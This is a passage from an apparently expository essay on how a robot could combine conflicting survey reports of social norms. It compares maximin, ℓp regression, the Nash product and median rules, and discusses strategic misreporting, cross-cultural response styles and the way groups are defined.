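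Botan and colleagues mention a refinement that would help here. Among the norm sets with the smallest gap, it picks the one whose greatest distance is smallest, which leaves only 100. But the refinement can only break ties, so it doesn't help in the example they use to prove that no rule can have both the maximin and equity properties. Two people answer six linked questions, one with 110000 and the other with 001100, and the only other consistent norm sets are 010000 and 111111. The distances are 1 and 3 for 010000, and 4 and 4 for 111111. The maximin property requires 010000. The equity property requires 111111, although both people are worse off with it and 111111 includes the last two statements, which they both reject.

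MaxHam avoids this mistake, but its ranking depends only on the people who are worst off. In another of their examples, one result is at distances 2, 6 and 6 from three people, and another is at distances 4, 4 and 6. The two results tie under MaxHam because the greatest distance is 6 in both. A designer could add a lexical rule, which compares the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are tied. This rule would select the second result.

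MaxHam and MaxEq also don't account for norm strengths. The norm set 011 looks bad in the table, but it includes the warning for B and omits the greetings for C, which match the answers those groups reported most strongly. If each group gains its reported strength when the robot does something and loses it when the robot doesn't, C does worst under 100 and A does worst under 011, each with a total of -0.3. A maximin rule therefore ties the two norm sets on this measure too.

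### Majorities and exaggeration

Neither property is compatible with majority rule, even when the majority's answers are consistent. Suppose one person answers 11 to two independent questions and another answers 00. Both egalitarian rules return a compromise, 10 or 01. If 98 more people answer 11, both rules still return 10 or 01, but majority rule returns 11.

Both properties also give people a reason to lie. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting, and Botan and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule has either property. Their proof uses only four possible norm sets, which could be the rooms a robot may enter out of six: none, the first two, the first three or all six. Suppose a tenant wants the robot to enter three rooms and a member of staff wants it to enter none. If both are honest, MaxHam and MaxEq allow two rooms. If the tenant claims to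 want all six, both rules allow three, which is what she wanted.

However, the maximin property does prevent people from gaining by cruder tactics, such as staying away or reporting the opposite of all their answers. Staying away removes a person's own distance from the calculation, and including that distance can only help them.

Under rules with the equity property, people can gain by misreporting their answers. Suppose one person truthfully answers 00000, another answers 01110, and the only other consistent norm sets are 00110, 10000 and 11111. The equity property requires 00110, which differs from the first person's answers on two questions. If the first person reports 11111 instead, it requires 10000, which differs from her true answers on only one. Botan and colleagues therefore recommend the maximin property where people may act strategically.

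Both rules are also hard to compute. Three independent questions allow eight norm sets, which a computer can check one by one, but 30 questions allow about a billion. Botan and colleagues suggest using solvers built for such search problems.

### Moving from majority to minority with one parameter

MaxHam works on yes-or-no answers. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose a method for graded judgements that lets a designer choose how egalitarian to be. For a single action, it chooses the norm strength $s$ that minimises

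$\left[\sum_i w_i\,|s_i - s|^p\right]^{1/p}$

where $s_i$ is the strength that person or group $i$ reports and $w_i$ is their weight. This is called $\ell_p$ regression. The parameter $p$ determines how much large disagreements count. At $p = 1$, the method returns a weighted median, and at $p = 2$ the weighted mean. As $p$ goes to infinity, only the greatest distance matters, and the result is the midpoint between the highest and lowest reports. Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p = 1$ utilitarian and $p = \infty$ egalitarian.

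With weights equal to the groups' sizes, $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ give the same median and mean for the lobby as before, while $p = \infty$ gives new norm strengths:

| Action | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting passers-by aloud | +0.4 | +0.09 | -0.25 |
| Recording video | +0.3 | -0.06 | -0.10 |
| Interrupting to warn of a minor hazard | -0.2 | +0.095 | +0.35 |

Group A wins on every action at $p = 1$ and loses on every action at $p = \infty$. The second result is odd for an egalitarian rule. It happens because the method picks a fair midpoint for each action separately, without accounting for the same group losing every time. MaxHam accounts for this by adding up each group's losses across the norm set.

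Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their method on 34 countries in the European Values Study. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of its people who consider religion important, and this share was one of the numbers they combined.

| | $p = 1$ | $p = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Countries weighted equally | 0.504 | 0.580 |
| Countries weighted by population | 0.444 | 0.580 |

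Weighting by population changes the result at $p = 1$ but not at $p = \infty$. The $p = \infty$ result, 0.580, is halfway between the highest value, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, Czechia's 0.22, and the other 32 countries don't affect it. Germany's 0.36 could rise to 0.80 without changing the result, but without Georgia the highest value would be Montenegro's 0.87 and the result would fall to 0.545.

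A value of $p$ between these extremes gives outliers some extra influence and still takes account of everyone else. But the effect of a given $p$ depends on what is being combined. In the population-weighted data, $p = 2.5$ gives a result closer to the egalitarian one for judgements about actions, but slightly closer to the utilitarian one for preferences between values. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) suggest using an intermediate $p$ when some groups take part less than others, to make up for this without overcompensating. They concede that finding the right $p$ is not straightforward.

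### What equality cost in a Dutch survey

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, compared both ends of this scale with their own method. They used data from 876 people who had evaluated six energy policies for a Dutch municipality. For each person and policy, the data marked each of five values, such as cost-effectiveness or cooperation, as relevant (1) or not (0). A person's utility was 0 if the collective answers matched their own, and it fell as the answers differed more, especially on values the person considered important.

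Under the egalitarian version of $\ell_p$ regression, everyone's utility for these answers was between -12.33 and -8. The utilitarian version had the widest range of all the methods and left some people with very low utilities. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues explain that egalitarian solutions reduce inequality even if this lowers most people's utility.

The data may have made this worse. If all reports are 0 or 1 and at least one person is on each side, the value that minimises the greatest distance to any report is always 0.5. A robot that used this rule on yes-or-no reports would treat everyone equally, but it would be undecided about every norm with even one dissenter.

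Their method forms separate agreements among people with similar views. It produced 45, eight, three or one agreement in the Dutch data, and 11, two or one for 36 European countries, depending on how far people were willing to move from their own answers. More people had high utilities than under the egalitarian rule, and with the European data even two agreements narrowed the range of utilities considerably. These results partly follow from the design, since the comparison used the measure of utility that their method maximises, and people are naturally closer to an agreement among like-minded people. Separate agreements also don't help a robot that needs one norm for everyone in the room.

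### The Nash product

The Nash product is a compromise between the highest total and the best minimum. Instead of adding up the groups' utilities, it multiplies them. In the version that Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe, the best option $x$ is the one that maximises

$\prod_{g} u_g(x)^{b_g}$

where $u_g(x)$ is the utility of group $g$ and $b_g$ is its size. Raising a group's utility from 1 to 2 doubles its factor, but raising it from 10 to 11 increases the factor by only 10%. The rule therefore favours groups that have little, but it will accept a small loss for them if others gain enough.

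*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of rules with a parameter for inequality aversion. When the parameter is 0, the rule maximises the average utility. At 1 it maximises the Nash product, and at infinity the lowest utility. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the Nash product as its main example for training one AI model on feedback from several parties.

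In the lobby example, suppose a group's utility is the number of questions on which the norm set matches its answer, and its size is its share of respondents. The head-count majority's norm set, 110, gives A a utility of three and B and C a utility of one each. The compromise, 100, gives each group a utility of two.

| Rule | Score of 110 | Score of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.1 | 2 | 110 |
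| Nash product | $3^{0.55} \approx 1.83$ | 2 | 100 |

Group size still affects the result under the Nash product. A gets everything it wants under the weighted sum once it has more than half of the respondents, but under the Nash product it needs more than 63%. Under MaxHam, A never gets everything it wants, whatever its size.

A norm set that gives some group none of its answers has a Nash product of zero, so the rule rejects it if any alternative gives every group something. This fits the idea that no group should lose on every question. But the result depends on where zero utility is set. If every group started with a utility of 1 before any questions were decided, A would get all its answers with only about 58% of respondents. Moore and colleagues use only utilities of at least 1, because the product behaves badly below that.

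### Which compromises people judge fair

Moore and colleagues tested whether people prefer the Nash product or the sum. Participants imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each benefiting three equally large groups to different degrees. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. They had to choose the "best compromise".

In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for every group. The first has the higher total savings ($203 against $153), but the product of the three groups' savings is about 13 times as high under the second.

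In the main experiment, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units. The sum and the Nash product lead to different choices in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios of this kind, and the researchers sampled 18 of those 162. When participants saw only numbers, they chose the Nash product's option in 116 of 216 responses, the sum's option in 37, and the third proposal in the rest. Some participants also saw charts that represented the sum as an area, the Nash product as a volume, or both. Their support for the Nash product was higher, at 67% to 76%, even when they saw only the chart designed to favour the sum.

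Participants also preferred the Nash product when it disagreed with the rule that maximises the lowest utility, or with a sum that penalises inequality. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the highest total to the highest minimum. So people seem to dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, but they don't want to sacrifice everything else to help the worst-off group.

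The experiment has limitations. Without charts, participants chose the option that both rules favoured in only 42% of responses. Guessing would have produced 33%, so many of them probably struggled with the numbers. All participants were adults in the United States, and only about a fifth of applicants passed the qualification test. They were judging benefits for other people. No proposal made any group worse off, whereas a robot's norms may impose something that a group strongly opposes. Because the groups were always equal in size, the experiment doesn't show whether people would protect a very small group at the expense of a large one.

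The choice between the two rules may also matter less often than the theory suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both to existing datasets, the rules gave different results in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in a dataset about moral dilemmas and in 89 of 12,600 cases in the Moral Machine data.

Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that small groups of people in Britain could agree on, and used different welfare rules to choose among its drafts. They too found no reliable difference between the rules, either in people's average rating of agreement or in the lowest rating within a group. Perhaps the drafts were too similar for the choice of rule to matter. Careful wording is less likely to satisfy everyone in the lobby, where the robot either films or doesn't.

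### Small and extreme groups

The main objection to egalitarian rules is that a tiny group can have as much influence as a huge one. Suppose a single visitor to the lobby counts as a fourth group and answers 011. The compromise 100 is at distance 3 from her answers, so MaxHam no longer selects it. Four norm sets now tie, each at most distance 2 from any group, and if a head count breaks the tie, the robot adopts 110. The visitor gets only one of her answers, but B and C each lose one as a result of her being counted, and A gets everything it wants.

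Extreme reports cause a similar problem under $\ell_p$ regression at $p = \infty$. If group A changed its report on the warning from -0.2 to -1, the midpoint would fall from +0.35 to -0.05 and the robot would stop giving the warning. If each respondent's report counted separately, a single respondent could cause the same change, whereas one person can barely move the mean of a large survey.

One reply is to give larger groups more weight. The Nash product does this through its exponents, so the lone visitor would barely affect it, as long as getting none of her answers didn't count as zero utility. A moderate value of $p$ also keeps the weights. But both solutions give less protection to small groups that need it. If group A made up 90% of respondents, the Nash product would give it everything it wanted in the lobby.

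Another reply is that a designer sometimes wants a small group to have extra influence. Abia and colleagues give the example of converting stairs to ramps in a city's participatory budget, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Ramps make a great difference to a few people and almost none to everyone else, so they may never win enough votes. Visitors with poor eyesight who depend on the robot's warnings are in the same position.

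But Abia and colleagues also describe a small group whose only goal is to undermine the budget process, and recommend a utilitarian rule that ignores this group. The formula treats these two groups the same because both are small and far from everyone else. Somebody has to decide which outliers deserve protection before choosing the rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers who exclude some views report what they exclude, who made that decision, and whether the exclusion affects some populations more than others.

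## Whether reported strengths can be compared between groups

Averaging lets group B's +0.9 for the hazard warning outweigh the weaker objections of groups A and C. That is reasonable if B really cares more, but B's members may use strong words for everything. A majority vote avoids this problem by ignoring strength, but it also gives B no extra weight when B does care more. Moore and colleagues write that directly comparing different groups' utilities is difficult to justify in advance, although Harsanyi argued that such comparisons are necessary.

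### What each rule needs

Suppose group $g$'s true strength for an action is $t_g$, and its members report

$s_g = c_g + k_g\,t_g$

The constant $c_g$ shifts all of group $g$'s answers up or down, for example because its members tend to agree with any statement. The positive factor $k_g$ stretches or compresses their answers, for example because they prefer the ends of the scale. Groups share a zero point if $c_g$ is 0 for all of them, and a unit if they all have the same $k_g$.

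When a robot uses average ratings to choose between two options, the shifts cancel out because they change both averages by the same amount. The factors don't cancel, so a group that stretches its answers has more influence per member. If the robot instead adopts any norm with a mean above 0, the shifts matter too. The respondent-weighted mean for filming in the lobby is -0.06, so a shift of slightly more than +0.06 in everyone's answers would make the robot film.

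The Nash product doesn't need a shared unit. Doubling one group's utilities multiplies the score of every option by the same number, so the same option wins. Adding 1 to the group's utilities can change the winner, so each group still needs a meaningful zero.

| Rule | What groups must share |
|---|---|
| Mean, to choose between options | Unit |
| Mean, to adopt norms above 0 | Unit and zero point |
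| Maximin rule on strengths | Unit and zero point |
| Nash product | Zero point |
| Median strength | Meaning of each point on the scale, but not equal spacing |
| Majority, consensus threshold or most-restrictive rule on one norm | Zero point |
| Majority between two options | Nothing |

A designer who uses averages can check how much the groups' scales would have to differ to change a result. In the lobby, scaling up A's reports by just over 36% would make the robot film, and scaling up C's by more than 50% would stop it from greeting people.

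### How much answering habits differ between countries

A response style is a tendency to answer survey questions in a certain way regardless of their content. Some people tend to agree, which is called acquiescence, while others favour the ends or the midpoint of the scale. Acquiescence mainly affects $c_g$ in the formula above, and the other two styles mainly affect $k_g$.

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, compared how 5,162 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. Japanese and Taiwanese students used the midpoint more than the North Americans did, and students in the United States used the extremes most. But the differences were small and generally did not change how the countries compared on individual questions.

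In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), Harzing summarises her earlier study of 26 countries, which found a similar pattern for China. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the midpoint and seldom the extremes, and respondents in Japan chose the midpoint more than those in any other country. However, Che and Lee note in *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans* that researchers have often hypothesised a midpoint response style in East Asian populations but seldom demonstrated it.

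The number of points on the scale also matters. In *Rating versus ranking*, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) asked students in 16 countries about their ideal job, using five-point scales with undergraduates and seven-point scales with MBA students. They measured differences between countries with the F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them.

| | Share of answers, 5 points | Share of answers, 7 points | F, 5 points | F, 7 points |
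|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 21.2% | 13.2% | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Extremes | 28.2% | 23.2% | 11.0 | 6.3 |
| Agreement | 67.9% | 71.5% | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| Disagreement | 10.3% | 14.6% | 21.4 | 14.0 |

The countries differed less on the longer scale, especially in how often they used the midpoint. Some of the reduction may be because the students and questions were also different. The result is still mildly reassuring about the household robot survey by Li and colleagues, which used a seven-point scale.

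Acquiescence seems to have only a small effect on national averages. *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research* (Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues, 2009) collected countries' mean scores on largely unrelated scales, such as anxiety, self-esteem and fairness at work. If people in some countries agreed with everything, those countries would score high on all the scales. The average correlation between scales was only 0.096 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.146), so a country's score on one scale explains about 1% of the variation in another.

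Other research suggests a larger effect. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (*Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*) cite a comparison of large surveys in which estimates of national acquiescence correlated at 0.5 to 0.7. But Fischer and colleagues argue that surveys on a single subject, such as values or work, can overestimate acquiescence, because a high average may also reflect what people really think.

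*The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras, 2006) found that national differences in response style change with the format of the question, so a designer can't simply look up a correction for each country. Smith and colleagues found the same for acquiescence across 55 cultural groups. When people rated their agreement with statements, acquiescence was strongest among those who saw themselves as similar to others, but when they rated how much a described person resembled them, it was strongest among those who saw themselves as self-reliant but connected to others.

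### Correcting the reports

Researchers can detect acquiescence by asking people whether they agree with opposite statements. Someone who agrees both that the robot should film and that it should not is probably agreeing regardless of what the statements say. Disagreeing with both is consistent, because the respondent may consider filming optional.

Standardising addresses stretched and compressed scales. The researcher subtracts each respondent's average from each of their answers, then divides the result by the spread of their answers, so that everyone has the same average and spread. Harzing and colleagues point out that this may also remove real differences. Afterwards, a group that cares strongly about everything looks the same as a group that cares weakly about everything.

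Suppose the lobby robot's designer keeps the zero point but divides each group's strengths by their average size, which is 0.30 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.50 for C. The respondent-weighted mean for filming rises from -0.06 to +0.12, so the robot films. This is correct if A's members understate their views, but not if they don't care very much. The warning narrowly passes at +0.015, but narrowly fails at -0.009 if the designer instead treats each group's strengths as a vector and scales the vectors to equal length. Both methods favour A on filming, for the same reason that vectors of equal length favoured majorities in the Moral Machine analysis.

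Anchoring vignettes use outside information to compare scales. Respondents rate a few short descriptions of other people's situations as well as their own. If one group rates the same description lower than another group does, the researcher adjusts the first group's self-ratings upwards. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues presented the method in 2004 with a survey about political influence. Chinese respondents had rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, but adjusting for the vignette ratings reversed the order.

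The method assumes that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves, and that everyone understands the vignettes alike. The second assumption is hard to meet with norms. A vignette about a robot interrupting a dinner can't serve as a common reference if groups disagree about interrupting dinners. Designers could instead describe an imaginary community and how it treats offenders, then ask how strong its norm is. Every group then rates the same facts, although groups may still interpret them differently.

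Malle's vocabulary replaces numbers with words such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden". Malle and colleagues suggest using them directly in norm surveys, for example by asking which actions are "required" in a context and which are only "suggested". The words seem stable among English speakers. In Malle's second study, ratings of terms that appeared in two lists differed by an average of only 0.09 on a ten-point scale. He leaves open whether a word has the same force for different kinds of action, such as harm and disloyalty.

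Translation is a bigger problem. Harzing and colleagues cite research in which English speakers rated the strength of "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87, while the equivalent Japanese terms scored 91 and 101, so the Japanese "good" was stronger than the English "very good". Repeating Malle's study in Japanese would not be enough to match the two vocabularies, because his participants rated words from 1 to 11 and response styles can affect those ratings too. Bilingual people could rank words from both languages in a single list, though they may not use either language quite as other speakers do.

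Another option is to tie the words to consequences, since Malle expects stronger norms to carry harsher sanctions. Respondents could say whether a robot that breaks a norm should apologise, be reprogrammed or leave the building. But groups may also differ in how readily they punish.

Researchers can also ask for rankings instead of ratings. Harzing and colleagues found that this generally reduced bias more than moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale did. Their respondents ranked the best three of seven solutions to a problem at work, so they couldn't give extreme or acquiescent answers. However, a ranking doesn't show whether the first choice is vital or only slightly better than the second, so it removes the information about intensity that averaging was meant to use.

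### Testing a correction on the household robot survey

When the American and Chinese ratings were pooled, the result matched the American preference in both the outfit and the bathroom scenarios, because the Americans' preferences looked stronger. But the Chinese respondents may simply have used less of the scale. Where Li and colleagues give overall means for both countries, the Chinese means range from 3.34 to 5.35 and the American means from 1.66 to 5.97.

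One rough test is to divide the gap between two options by the average of their standard deviations, separately for each country:

| Scenario | US gap | China gap | US gap, standardised | China gap, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit (US honest, China tactful) | 1.46 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| Bathroom (US go in, China knock) | 1.03 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The American answer still wins in both cases. To reverse the results, Chinese respondents would have to make up about 74% of the sample for outfits and 81% for the bathroom, compared with 76% and 82% using the raw ratings.

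The test makes simple compression an unlikely explanation. For the Chinese answer to win with the actual numbers of respondents, the Chinese gap would have to be more than 2.2 times as large for outfits and 3.1 times as large for the bathroom. If a narrower use of the scale had shrunk the gaps that much, it should also have shrunk the Chinese standard deviations, but these are on average 86% as large as the American ones for outfits and 97% for the bathroom. Compression could still be the cause if Chinese respondents disagreed with each other much more than Americans did.

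The test can't show that Americans cared more. A standard deviation across respondents reflects real disagreement as well as response style, so dividing by it lowers the strengths for a country whose respondents disagree. Standardising each person's answers would be better, and the survey's 39 options might be enough for that, but it requires the individual responses.

The small Chinese gap for outfits also has a simpler explanation. Chinese respondents wanted tact for the robot's owner and for friends but honesty for strangers, and the gap looks small mainly because these opposite preferences partly cancel out in the overall means. The standardised Chinese gap is 0.84 for owners, 0.99 for friends and 0.84 for strangers. All three are at least as large as the American gap of 0.81, which hardly depended on whose outfit it was. Something similar could have happened with the bathroom ratings,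 which Li and colleagues don't break down by both country and type of emergency.

### Exaggerating to change the result

Apart from unintentional differences in response style, respondents may deliberately overstate their views to get their way. In the lobby, the robot doesn't film under the respondent-weighted mean because A reports only +0.3. If A's members all reported slightly more than +0.41, the mean would be positive and the robot would film. If they reported about +0.95, they could bring the mean to +0.3, the strength they actually prefer.

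In a survey of 500 people, 43 of A's 275 members could reverse the result by exaggerating their reports to +1. Under the group-weighted mean, even a unanimous +1 from A would only produce a tie.

B and C can also report extreme values. If everyone reports +1 or -1, averaging gives the same answers as a majority vote, and B no longer gets the warning it got by reporting its view honestly.

The median resists this kind of exaggeration. Suppose each respondent has an ideal strength for a norm and likes the result less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Someone whose ideal is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating, and reporting a number below it could only move the result further from their ideal. The same is true if everyone above the median coordinates.

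The economist Hervé Moulin generalised this in 1980. He studied rules that use only people's ideal points, treat respondents equally and never choose a result that everyone would want to move in the same direction. Such a rule is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences exactly when it takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n-1$ extra values that the designer fixes in advance. If the designer sets them all to -1, the median is the lowest report. The simplest version of the most-restrictive rule, applied to individuals, is therefore strategyproof in this sense too.

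The cost of this protection is that the median also ignores sincere intensity, such as B's +0.9 for the warning.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Strategyproof rules are very hard to find without a restriction such as single-peaked preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a limit on rules that pick one option when at least three options can win and people may rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, either one person always gets their favourite among the options that can win, or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting.

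Collecting norm strengths avoids the problem in Arrow's theorem but doesn't rule out strategic voting, because Gibbard's theorem covers any kind of ballot. Majority voting on a single yes-or-no question gives respondents no reason to vote strategically, since only two results are possible. But three such questions produce eight possible norm sets. Suppose a respondent wants the robot to film and give warnings, but would rather it did neither than film without warning. If she expects the vote for warnings to fail, she should vote against filming, even though her favourite norm set includes it.

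The theorem only guarantees that such situations exist. It doesn't show that they are common, or that respondents would recognise them.

### Whether survey respondents would exaggerate

Most respondents in online norm surveys have little reason to exaggerate. Li and colleagues paid each participant $1 for a 15-minute survey about an imaginary robot, and the answers would not affect any robot in the participants' homes. Carelessness was a larger problem, and the researchers discarded 37% of the American responses and 33% of the Chinese ones as unfinished, rushed or inattentive.

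People who share a building with the robot have more to gain from exaggerating. Exaggerating is also easy under averaging, because a person who only cares whether the robot films can report +1 or -1 without knowing what anyone else will say, whereas the respondent who votes against filming because she expects the warning to lose has to predict the other votes. If the building repeats the survey every few months, residents can also see which answers changed the robot's behaviour. A mean that reflects intensity in the first survey could therefore end up close to a head count in later ones, which would favour group A.

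## Who counts as a group, and whether groups must share one norm set

Exaggerating isn't the only way to gain influence over the robot. If every group has the same weight, a group can also gain by counting as several groups. Suppose group A in the lobby is the staff of one company, and the designer lists the company's departments as separate groups. Nobody changes an answer, but the group-weighted means change, and so does the vote among groups:

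| A counts as | Greeting | Filming | Warning | Groups for and against filming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group | -0.10 | -0.23 | +0.20 | 1–2 |
| 2 groups | +0.025 | -0.10 | +0.10 | 2–2 |
| 3 groups | +0.10 | -0.02 | +0.04 | 3–2 |
| 5 groups | +0.19 | +0.07 | -0.03 | 5–2 |

With two departments, the robot starts greeting people and the vote on filming becomes a tie. With five departments, the result matches A's preference on all three actions under both rules.

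Combining groups can also change what the robot does. If the designer treated B and C as one group, its mean for greetings would be -0.29, and the group-weighted mean would rise from -0.10 to +0.06. B's mild support would dilute C's strong objection, and the robot would greet people.

Splitting a unanimous group changes nothing under the most-restrictive rule or MaxHam, because the new groups report what the old one did. Splitting a divided group can still change the result.

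### Rules that resist splitting

Counting people instead of groups removes the problem, because A has 55% of the respondents however many departments it has. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) gives a similar result for dividing a bankrupt firm's assets. If claims are positive rational numbers, paying creditors in proportion to their claims is the only rule that prevents identical creditors from gaining by merging or splitting their claims. The equivalent for norms is influence in proportion to membership, as under the respondent-weighted mean. But this gives up the protection for small groups that was the reason for counting groups.

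Research on online voting deals with the same problem, since a person with several accounts is like a group that splits into identical parts. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) call a rule false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting the same vote more than once. They combine this with participation, which means nobody does worse by voting than by staying away.

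If both conditions hold, a duplicate vote can't change the result. By the first condition, the voter must like the result without the duplicate at least as much as the result with it. By the second, the duplicate, who has the same preferences, must like the result with the duplicate vote at least as much as the result without it. Voters in this model are never indifferent between different results, so the two results must be the same.

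Bonifacio and Fioravanti also report a theorem by Fioravanti and Massó about choosing a subset of items, such as the actions a robot may take. It assumes that whether a person wants one item doesn't depend on which other items are chosen. Under that assumption, a rule that is strategyproof, false-name-proof and able to produce every subset must require either one vote or everyone's vote for each item.

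If each lobby group has one vote, the robot does all three actions when one vote is enough and none of them when all three votes are required. The designer can choose between these two rules separately for each action, for example by requiring every group's consent to filming but only one group's request for hazard warnings. This fits the earlier argument for treating recording and warnings differently, but majority rule and any other rule between these two are ruled out.

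These results concern exact copies, whereas real departments usually differ a little. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose that similar items share some of their weight. They had benchmarks in mind, where many near-identical tests shouldn't dominate the score. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extend the idea to any measure of distance, mainly to limit the influence of coordinated posts on social media. A simple version works as follows:

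1. Choose a distance $r$ and link all items that are no further apart than $r$.
2. Put linked items with the same neighbours into one class.
3. Give every class the same total weight and share it equally among the members.
4. Repeat this for a range of distances and average the weights.

Suppose the distance between two lobby groups is the largest difference between their reported strengths on any action. B is then 1.1 from both A and C, and A is 1.3 from C. If every distance in the range is below 1.1, A's identical departments always form one class with a third of the weight, so the mean for greetings stays at -0.10.

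The result depends on which distance measure the designer chooses. If the designer measures distance on filming alone, B and C are identical at -0.5 and share one weight. The mean for filming then rises from -0.23 to -0.10, and a vote with one vote per class ends in a tie. Sharing a weight is reasonable for copied posts, but when two real groups both object to filming, an aggregation rule should count both. Berriaud and Wattenhofer contrast benchmarks, where tasks need not count equally, with ordinary voting, where equal treatment is essential.

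### Weighting by sample, population or exposure

Even the weights given to respondents depend on decisions that have little to do with the robot. In the household robot survey by Li and colleagues, Chinese respondents have 59% of the weight based on sample size, but would have about 80% if countries were weighted by population. A manufacturer could also weight countries by how many robots it expects to sell in each, which may give Chinese respondents a third share.

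Within a building, a designer could weight people by their exposure to the robot. If members of C spend more than 1.5 times as long in the lobby as everyone else, weighting by time makes the mean for greetings negative. This seems fair if C's members are receptionists who hear the robot greet people all day.

But exposure differs between actions. A receptionist may hear 200 greetings a day and never need a hazard warning, while an occasional visitor with poor eyesight may need one on every visit. Exposure can also change in response to the norm. People who dislike the camera might start using a side entrance, and would then have less say about the camera.

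### People who belong to several groups

The lobby example puts everyone in exactly one group, but real people belong to several, based on their employer, age, nationality and perhaps a disability. Suppose a building has 60 tenants and 40 staff, and that six of the tenants and four of the staff have poor eyesight. If tenants, staff and people with poor eyesight each get a third of the weight, those ten people have 40% of it, because each of them counts in two groups.

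Dividing people into groups that don't overlap, such as "tenants with poor eyesight", avoids double counting. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 possible groups, more than the 736 respondents in the household robot survey.

A designer can also assign weights directly to people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this when choosing whose preferences to check with human feedback before training a language model, while AI models guess the rest. Members of a designated group get extra weight, and so do people whose preferences the training data represent least accurately. These may be different people, because a group that is especially important to an application may already be well represented.

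In one of Ding and colleagues' settings, members of the designated group count double, so a group with 10% of the people has 18% of the weight. But they prove that if the priority for poorly represented people is strong enough, and a single allocation is best for whoever is worst represented, that allocation wins whether or not the designated group has extra weight.

They also prove that suitable group weights can give every group a minimum standard of representation whenever this is possible. The result assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group.

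### What a group's label can hide

Groups with different labels can also differ in other ways. In the household robot survey by Li and colleagues, the American sample had an average age of 40.6 and was 49% male, while the Chinese sample had an average age of 30.9 and was 36% male. The researchers also recruited the two samples through different online platforms. An apparent difference between countries could therefore partly be a difference in age, gender or kind of survey worker.

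In the published results, Chinese respondents rated tact about an outfit 1.20 points higher than Americans did, and the share of women among them was 13 percentage points higher. By a rough calculation, gender alone could explain the gap only if women rated tact more than nine points higher than men, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7.

Age could explain the difference in outfit ratings only if ratings fell by 1.2 points per decade of age. Given the spread of ages and ratings, that would require a correlation between age and rating of about 0.6 to 0.7 within each country, which is implausibly strong for a survey question. But Chinese respondents rated knocking before entering the bathroom only 0.47 points higher, and a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 could explain that. Country is therefore a more trustworthy explanation for the outfit difference than for the bathroom difference.

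Li and colleagues collected respondents' age, gender, education and familiarity with robots, so anyone with the individual answers could test whether these factors explain the answers better than country does. If the answers on knocking depended mainly on age, a robot that adapted to its owner's age would serve people better than one with a setting for each country.

### Groups named in advance and groups found in the answers

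Designers can group people who answer alike, as Polis does, instead of naming the groups in advance, as Remesh's organisers typically do.

The choice of groups can reverse a result. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women accept greetings, and a norm passes only if a majority of each group accepts it. With men and women as the groups, the norm passes. If the designer instead groups people by their answer to this question, everyone in one group rejects greetings, so the norm fails. Grouping people by their answers to many questions weakens this effect but still tends to separate people who disagree, which makes consensus between groups harder to reach.

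Groups formed from people's answers can, however, reveal similarities that preset labels miss. When Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues divided 36 European countries into two groups by their answers about religion, divorce and same-sex parents, Italy and Portugal joined a group of mainly Eastern European countries. A designer who had named the groups in advance might well have placed both countries with Western Europe.

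Named groups have practical advantages over groups based on survey answers. They exist before the survey, so adding questions can't change them, and their members can choose a representative. A robot may also be able to recognise staff by their badges, but it can't see which group a stranger's survey answers would put them in.

### Predicting each person's answer

Perhaps the designer shouldn't merge divergent reports at all. *StARS* (July 2026) avoids merging them by predicting a particular person's rating of a robot action instead of the average rating. It uses matrix factorisation, a method from recommender systems that can predict how someone would rate a film they haven't seen, based on their other ratings and other people's.

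The starting point is a table with a row for each person and a column for each scene, in which most ratings are missing. StARS fills the gaps with the formula

$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = \left(p_u \odot (q_i + h_i) + h_i\right)^{\top} r_a + b_u + b_i + b$

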